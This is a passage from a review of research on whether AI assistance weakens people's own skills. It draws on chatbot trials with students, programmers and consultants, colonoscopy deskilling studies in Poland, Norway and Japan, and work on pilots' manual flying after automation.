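In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions of the kind used in the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three alone. The AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%.

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

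| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Problems solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no assistant | – | 77% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is harmless. Those who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group, although both had practised without AI. Merely having access to the assistant is unlikely to have helped them, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and those who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups' scores on the three easy problems did not differ significantly, but those problems are a crude measure of ability.

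Other studies are also weaker because participants chose whether to get AI help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen help with logic puzzles later solved fewer per minute alone than people who had not (3.42 against 3.86).

### Students, programmers and consultants

Testing whether the kind of help matters requires assigning it at random, as Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on the older model GPT-4. The rest used GPT Tutor, which ran on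 the same model but was also given correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the control group averaged only 32 out of 100 in the exam, so the 17% reduction was about 5 points.

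Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base did this harm mainly because students used it as a "crutch", asking for the answer without working through the problem. If so, a more accurate model would not have prevented the harm. Students could also have learned GPT Base's mistakes, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers to the practice problems. But students did not do clearly worse on exam problems that resembled the ones where it made more errors of logic.

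Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller trial with 52 professional programmers, most of them junior. All knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, the AI group finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been chance.

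The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower than the control group, a relative drop of about a quarter. Anthropic describes this as 17% lower, but it isn't the same measure as the 17% in the Turkish school. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic suggests that the control group learned more about this because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers at work. The seven who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who let it do all the work averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own ways of working, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between GPT Base and GPT Tutor.

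The largest of these trials in a single company found neither a gain nor a loss once the assistant was removed. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group data science tasks outside their normal work. One group received ChatGPT and training in its use, and the other was trained to use websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Of those who started, 487 finished two tasks of up to 90 minutes each. The ChatGPT group scored 49, 20 and 18 percentage points higher on the three types of task. But when everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, the two groups did equally well.

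Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger only while they have it on. The comparison fits their results, though they found no sign that using ChatGPT had weakened people's own skills. The ChatGPT group did no worse than people who had struggled through the same tasks without it. However, the test had only five questions. One asked for the chance of getting three heads in a row, and a consultant's answer to that is weak evidence of whether they had learned to clean data in Python.

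The most famous experiment in this field is one of the least informative about ability. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Eighteen came back for a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written unaided were given it. Sensors on the scalp showed weaker connectivity between brain regions in the former ChatGPT users than in people used to writing unaided. But the former ChatGPT users had also had less practice writing essays unaided, and weaker connectivity does not mean a worse essay. With so few people, one or two unusual participants could change the result.

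### Experiments that found no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm in a trial about as large as Liu's. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to reply to an email from an imaginary boss, using a short report to work out what had gone wrong in a business and propose a solution. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same case without the assistant.

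The assistant improved the replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among people with more. On the later questions, which everyone answered without the assistant, the less educated AI users still did 0.17 standard deviations better than similar people who had never had it. The more educated AI users did 0.07 better than their own comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance. People could earn supermarket gift cards for good answers both with and without the assistant, so they had a reason to keep trying after it was taken away.

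The gain came from a question asking what had caused the business problem, and many AI users had just read the assistant's explanation of it. They could have remembered that explanation without getting better at diagnosing other cases, so the gain does not show that they had become better at solving business problems. Cruces and colleagues say that gains "carry over" rather than calling this learning, because nobody had to solve a new problem.

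Among AI users who had asked for help with most of the task, those who spent longer than average on it scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the unassisted questions than those who spent less time, although the two groups' original replies were equally good. This could mean that people learn from an assistant's answer only if they spend time on it, but careful people may spend longer on everything.

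Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an assistant that suggested replies in customer chats. As Cruces and colleagues recount, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents gained about twice as much. During occasional outages, when agents had to answer customers alone, those who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, and those who had used it longer improved more.

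The agents seem to have learned from the assistant. If it had mainly weakened their skills, longer use should have made them perform worse during outages, and it did not. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because the company introduced the assistant in stages and the outages were accidents. Speed in routine chats may also hide a decline in how well agents handle rare and difficult ones. But this is one of the few studies in which people had used an AI assistant in their own job before it was taken away.

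Several other experiments found a benefit or no difference:

- Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later.
- In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing a board game with AI help finished with 27 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for people without help. When they played alone, there was no reliable difference.
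- *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people immediately but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

The table shows the main results on a common scale. Negative numbers mean that people who had used AI did worse alone than people who had not.

| Task | After AI | Never had AI | Difference in standard deviations |
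|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | 27% | 32% | −0.19 |
| School mathematics, hints only | 32% | 32% | −0.01 |
| New programming library | 50% | 67% | −0.74 |
| Business case, less educated adults | – | – | +0.17 |
| Business case, more educated adults | – | – | +0.07 |

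The two results of about −0.2 come from the most careful tests of ordinary chatbots and are probably a better guide to the usual size of the harm than the larger numbers. The first fractions experiment had the attrition flaw, and the programming trial was small.

### Why do some people get worse and others better?

The simplest explanation is displaced practice, meaning that users lose a chance to practise when an assistant solves a problem for them. If so, people should lose more when the assistant does more of the work, and even highly motivated people should be affected. The Turkish experiment fits this explanation well, because GPT Base harmed exam scores and GPT Tutor, which left more of the work to the students, did not. The programmers' trouble with finding errors also fits well.

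*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, students on a commercial learning platform spent less time on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve, and learned less from them. The study was observational, but it followed far more people for far longer than any of the trials.

Liu's materials also point to practice, because one of the three final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among the practice problems. People in the control group had tried to solve it a few minutes earlier and had seen the solution if they got it wrong, while many AI users had probably only copied the answer.

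Liu and colleagues put more weight on reduced persistence, the tendency to give up sooner after using AI. AI users skipped more problems in all three experiments, though in the second the difference could have been chance (10% against 7%). Skipped problems count as wrong, so skipping could explain part of the gap in scores. If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, it would explain at most 9 of the 17 points in the first experiment, 3 of 6 in the second and 7 of 13 in the third. At least about half of the gap therefore came from wrong answers. Some of those may also reflect low effort, but skip rates don't measure that.

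If lack of effort were the main cause, the harm should also shrink when people have something to gain by trying. Participants in Liu's experiments received a flat fee and knew they would not be penalised for mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, Cruces and colleagues paid for good answers and found no harm. But the Turkish exams counted towards students' grades, and the GPT Base students still did worse. Lack of effort is also unlikely to explain a result by Barcaui, which Fan describes. In a surprise test 45 days after studying, people who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than people who had studied in the traditional way. They had probably learned less in the first place, since it is hard to see why losing the chatbot would still have discouraged them a month and a half later.

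Liu and colleagues suggest that people give up sooner because instant answers change their sense of how long a task should take. After an assistant has solved a dozen problems in seconds each, spending two minutes on one feels slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do alone, and so have less reason to keep going.

The contrast with instant answers should be strongest just after the assistant is removed and fade as people get used to working alone again. It should also affect tasks they never had the assistant for. Researchers could let people use AI for reading questions and then test them on fractions without it. These people should do worse than a control group if contrast is the cause, but not if displaced practice is, because neither group would have practised fractions. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of task before and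 after removal, and only three test problems, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

AI can also improve unaided performance by showing people good examples. A novice support agent who sees hundreds of well-worded replies may start to write similar ones. If this explanation is right, people with the most to learn should gain the most, as the Argentine results suggest, although the difference between the education groups on the unassisted questions was not statistically significant. The quality of the examples should also matter. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who had no help.

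But good examples are not enough. GPT-5 had the correct solutions in Liu's experiments, and the people who used it still did worse. They could copy an answer without reading how to reach it, whereas a support agent's assistant leaves more of the job to the agent, who has to read the suggested reply, decide whether it suits the customer and often change it.

People lose practice when an assistant does the work for them, but they can also learn from the good examples it produces. Together, these two effects explain most of the results, and whether an assistant helps or harms depends on which is larger. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI only assessed and guided them. They lost no practice, gained feedback, and improved by almost a full standard deviation.

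Fan reaches a similar view but cautions that researchers have randomly assigned different kinds of assistant, not how much thinking people do when they use one. Someone can copy a hint without thinking, or check a complete answer line by line. It is therefore plausible that outcomes depend on who does the thinking, but most of the direct evidence for this comes from people who chose their own way of working.

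### Did anyone lose a skill they already had?

Most of these experiments measured never-skilling. The engineers had no knowledge of Trio, the consultants were working outside their own field, and the Turkish students were still learning the mathematics. In the programming trial, the AI group learned less about Trio but did not become worse at anything they could do before. The news story *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) nevertheless presents the trial as evidence that AI degrades engineers' abilities.

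Liu's experiments come closer to testing an established skill, because adults have usually learned fractions at school, though many had probably not used them for years. A faded skill can come back quickly with practice (savings), and the control group practised for several minutes before the final problems. The people who copied answers may have been almost as rusty at the start of the test as at the start of the session. In that case they had lost nothing (U1 would be close to U0), and the gap arose because the control group had improved.

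In the second fractions experiment, the final problems were harder than the three easy ones at the start, but the control group solved about the same share of both, which suggests that they had improved. People who asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones. Their ability may have declined, but they would also have done worse on harder problems if it had stayed the same. To separate missed practice from any other harm, researchers could add a group that rests for ten minutes before the test.

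Most of the tests also came soon after the AI was taken away. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. In the Turkish school, each exam was in the same session as the practice. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, notes that chatbots were still a novelty at the time and that the researchers measured only short-term outcomes. Barcaui's test came later, at 45 days, but it measured how much people remembered from one period of study.

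Repeated use over weeks might have different effects, but there is little evidence on this. In a study described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, people's accuracy before they received AI help did not detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new questions just after using it declined over the weeks. The decline could be an early sign of growing reliance, or of boredom. The same paper concludes that the experiments on mathematics, reading and programming do not by themselves show a lasting loss of skill.

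None of the randomised trials gave AI to some members of a group of already skilled workers for years and then tested the whole group without it. The fall in doctors' adenoma detection after AI became routine is closer to such a test, but those doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI. Short trials are no substitute, because job skills hardly fade within a day and disuse alone would barely lower performance in a 13-minute experiment.

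## Do experienced doctors lose skill when AI assists them routinely?

The chatbot trials mostly tested people who were still learning. Colonoscopy provides better evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have, because researchers compared what the same doctors found without AI before and after they had worked with it. In Poland, experienced doctors working without AI found clearly fewer precancerous growths after it was introduced, but experienced doctors in Norway showed no significant change.

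### What the AI does

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The main aim is to find polyps, which are growths on the lining, especially the precancerous kind, called adenomas. The doctor can usually remove them during the procedure.

Computer-aided detection is AI software that analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. It takes over only part of the search. The doctor still has to move the camera to show the whole lining and decide whether a marked spot is a polyp.

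Patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, or to die of it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. The extra adenomas found with AI are mostly tiny ones that were already in view, and it is unclear how much finding them protects patients. If they are right, a fall in a doctor's unassisted rate could harm patients more than an equal rise with AI would help them.

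AI raises the rate in most trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the average was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The benefit is less certain in everyday practice. Zhou's own hospital tried one system for three months and found no significant difference (40.1% with AI, 41.8% without). heise's *Colonoscopy study* reports a German trial in which AI gave highly experienced doctors no significant gain.

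### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised screening trial. From then on, the system turned on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unassisted procedures from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They excluded all routine screening and each centre's first 100 procedures after AI was introduced.

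The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. In unassisted procedures, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a commentary by Omer Ahmad of University College London, who called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

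The rate fell at all four centres, but a few doctors account for most of the change. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients after AI arrived, and about 26 of them would have been the women's patients.

Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, thinks the results suggest that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates, since doctors who have had an unusually good few months tend to have a more ordinary few months afterwards, with or without AI.

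### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and their diagnostic procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work could have left doctors hurried or tired. But the count leaves out the screening procedures that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. The new patients could be a bigger problem for the study if they had fewer adenomas.

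After AI arrived, more of the patients were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%) and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Budzyń and colleagues argue that detection should have risen, because men have more adenomas and because more patients had sedation, which typically helps. But in their data sedation made almost no difference to detection (25.9% with it, 25.1% without), and younger patients have far fewer adenomas. The study adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the procedure was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou thinks some of the difference between the groups probably remained after the adjustment.

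On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although that difference could be chance. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, we would expect this pattern, with a lower rate on unassisted days and AI making up some of the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that getting used to AI made the doctors worse without it, in which case AI did not fully make up for the decline even when they were using it. They add that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already declined.

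The study had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while taking the scope out. Those data would have helped to settle whether the doctors had started to hurry or were looking for as long as before and noticing less.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises another objection: the study's other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

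| Unassisted procedures | Before AI | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

This objection is only partly right. Adenomas per procedure fell by 20%, almost as much as the detection rate (21%). The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), but the number of adenomas varies so much between patients that such a change is hard to confirm. Advanced adenomas and cancers did hold steady, but Siddique points out that cancers and large polyps are much easier to see, so a less watchful doctor might still find nearly all of them.

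Even if the doctors did get worse, ordinary skill decay is an unlikely explanation. Three months is very little time to forget how to find adenomas, and the doctors were still practising, since 648 of their 1,382 procedures in that period were unassisted. Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was on. That experiment supports only part of the explanation, because it measured how people search with the aid. A doctor who has stopped searching thoroughly could presumably recover much faster than one who has forgotten what to look for.

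In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what AI does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining. The study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists learn to look for the software's markings instead of polyps. They are particularly concerned about sessile serrated lesions, a type of precancerous polyp that the study did not count.

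In their reply to van de Sande and the other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be greater for those lesions, because they take more mental effort to detect. But they describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors lose AI altogether. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three outpatient clinics performed colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The target was at least 100 procedures per doctor in each phase, and the analysis covers 5,013 in total. Six of the doctors were experienced (more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies)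 and seven were inexperienced (100 to 1,000).

The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, judging its size against an instrument inside the bowel, instead of using the adenoma detection rate. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it needs no laboratory test and correlates with the adenoma detection rate. But it depends on the doctor's estimate of size and excludes the tiny polyps that AI is best at helping doctors find.

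| Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first phase and the last was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This estimate is adjusted for differences between doctors but not for patients' age, sex or reason for the procedure. Three of the six doctors had higher rates at the end and three had lower rates.

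The trial is compatible with a loss among the experienced doctors almost as large as the Polish one, and also with a small improvement. Starting from 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would lower the rate to about 23%, and one of 1.12 would raise it to about 31%.

The experienced doctors also detected no more with AI than they had before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and report that some endoscopists found its sound signal especially disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the software had little chance to become dependent on it, so their results may not apply to doctors who rely on AI.

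The inexperienced doctors clearly benefited while they had AI (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), but they showed little sign of keeping that gain after it was removed (odds ratio 1.03 compared with the first phase, 0.79 to 1.34). Their rate after removal, 36.3%, looks as though they kept more than half of the gain only because different doctors did most of the procedures in the last phase. The three with the lowest starting rates did 299 procedures in the first phase and only 56 in the last, which raised the group's average. The other four barely changed, going from 37.5% to 38.8%.

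It is harder to tell whether AI held back the inexperienced doctors' learning. Their last-phase procedures came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and they might have improved in that time without AI. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so it measured U0 and U1 but not U*, and some never-skilling could have occurred despite the stable results. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to learn.

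### Could both results be right?

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| AI at the time of the later test | Still in use on other days | Gone |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Device | ENDO-AID, switched on automatically | GI Genius, switched on by the doctor |
| Unassisted rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
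| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Polish estimate lies outside the Norwegian confidence interval, but the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. By a rough calculation, the Polish odds ratio is 0.74 times the Norwegian one (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.03, p ≈ 0.07). Chance could therefore explain the disagreement, although a difference this large would be unlikely if the true effects were the same. A true odds ratio of about 0.8, equivalent to a fall from 28% to 24%, would fit both studies.

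If both estimates are close to the truth, the most interesting explanation comes from Pedersen and colleagues. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, so they may have kept the habit of waiting for a box to appear. The Norwegians knew no box would appear, so they could go back to searching for themselves. The loss would then be a lapse of attention that ends once the AI is permanently removed.

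For a hospital, this would make a sudden AI failure more dangerous than a planned withdrawal. During an outage, doctors would still have the habits they had formed with AI, as in Poland, whereas doctors who had worked without it for months would be back to normal, as in Norway. The Norwegian trial does not show how long the return to normal takes, because it reports one average for the whole last phase, which could hide a few bad weeks just after removal.

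The results would also be compatible if AI made doctors less likely to notice small growths but not large ones. The Polish study found a fall in adenoma detection overall, counting adenomas of any size, but no fall for advanced adenomas. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres and found no significant fall. The experienced Norwegian doctors might then have lost the same ability as the Polish ones without anyone measuring it, so their results would not show that the loss is temporary.

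A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work without AI, to use it on alternate days, or to use it for several months and then stop. All three groups would count polyps of every size and work during the same months, so a change in the country's screening programme would affect them equally.

### Three years of mixed use in Japan

A study at a Japanese hospital partly tested the lapse explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and it tracks detection there from 2021 to 2023. As in Poland, the same doctors worked both with and without AI. The analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

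The researchers kept a running tally of whether detection was better or worse than expected. Unassisted detection improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI, and did not change significantly among those who had started below 25%. If having AI on some days makes doctors careless on the others, their unassisted detection should have declined.

The lapse may have been a short-lived reaction to a new device, which would be visible in three months of Polish data but not in three years of Japanese data. The doctors may also have improved simply through experience, hiding a cost of AI, since the study had no group that never used it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but notes that they come from a single hospital and that the team included developers of the AI system. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline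 was worst among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong, since all 19 were highly experienced.)

Henry and East noticed a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the procedures without AI and only 16 in an equal number with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues answer that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. That is plausible, because a growth of that size is hard to overlook. But this explanation also means that the patients were imperfectly matched, which weakens any comparison between rooms with and without AI. Okumura and colleagues accept that research on deskilling in colonoscopy does not yet allow definite conclusions.

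### Trainees and other specialties

Evidence on doctors who learn with AI from the start is even thinner. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better in independent practice than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

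*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and confirmed that AI helps beginners while they use it. It says research should prioritise how they later perform without AI. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it.

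There is almost no direct evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for research on AI and doctors' diagnostic performance, including how well they work without AI after using it. Of the review's nine main studies, only the Polish one measured that. None of the nine concerns pathology, and those on radiology address other questions, such as whether AI support improves detection or whether doctors follow wrong advice. Sánchez selected the studies alone and did not aim for a complete list. The nine do not include the Norwegian trial or the Japanese study, so the review may have missed other relevant studies too.

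Researchers can easily study AI assistance without checking whether doctors lose skill. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The three published analyses cover detection, workload and cancers that appeared between screenings, but not whether the radiologists' unassisted reading changed. Reading so many fewer images could considerably reduce their practice.

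In the closest radiology experiment, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The experiment therefore shows the effect of expecting support rather than losing it. In lung medicine, *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed specialists about the risk, which provides evidence of their fears but not of their performance.

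## Can pilots still take over from the autopilot?

A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to keep the aircraft flying and, unlike a doctor who loses AI assistance, can't slow down and look again. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who have to take over from automation may struggle. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic control system and step in when it fails, but also drew examples from the cockpit.

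### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Operators then get less practice at controlling the process, and physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgment of how strongly to act and when. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argues that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring the automation may have become an inexperienced one.

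Taking over also tends to require more skill than usual, because when an operator has to step in, something is probably wrong with the process. When the output starts to swing, an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last action was a mistake.

Mental skills also fade without use. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how an industrial plant behaves mostly by running it. In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once controlled them by hand. They would lose their skills through lack of practice (deskilling). Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have because they would never have learned them (never-skilling).

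Operators also can't stay ready just by watching closely. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Automation can make flying safer even if it makes pilots worse at handling failures, because they may have fewer failures to handle. In an invented example, pilots of an older aircraft face 100 serious failures a year and mishandle 2% of them, while pilots of a more automated one face ten and mishandle 10%. The second group is five times as likely to mishandle a given failure, but it mishandles one a year instead of two.

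### Which flying skills hold up?

In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 US airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All had originally trained without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. Only two still practised that way at least sometimes. None still practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

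The table shows how often they made a significant error without this equipment.

| Skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying an approach | Staying lined up with the runway | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| | Staying on the descent path | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| | Keeping within 10 knots of the assigned speed | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| | Keeping within 300 feet of the assigned altitude | 0 of 48 |
| Navigating by radio beacons | Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
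| | Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| | Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| | Identifying where to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| | Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Hand-flying was weakest when the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it. (The paper's text reverses these two conditions, but its table gives them this way round.)

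Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error. The others still remembered how to work the equipment, since nearly all of them tuned the beacon and flew to it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

Casner and colleagues also switched off the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem in time. When one altimeter gave false readings, 11 of the 16 pilots checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.) Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times,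 and one set it off 13 times.

Some of these errors were correlated with mind-wandering. About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (r = 0.76). Mind-wandering was not related to errors in hand-flying.

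Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills if they stop following the flight while the computer handles it. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The experimenters also measured attention on the day of the test, so the correlation could reflect concentration that day rather than years of inattention. Nobody had tested the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft (U0), so some of the errors may predate the move.

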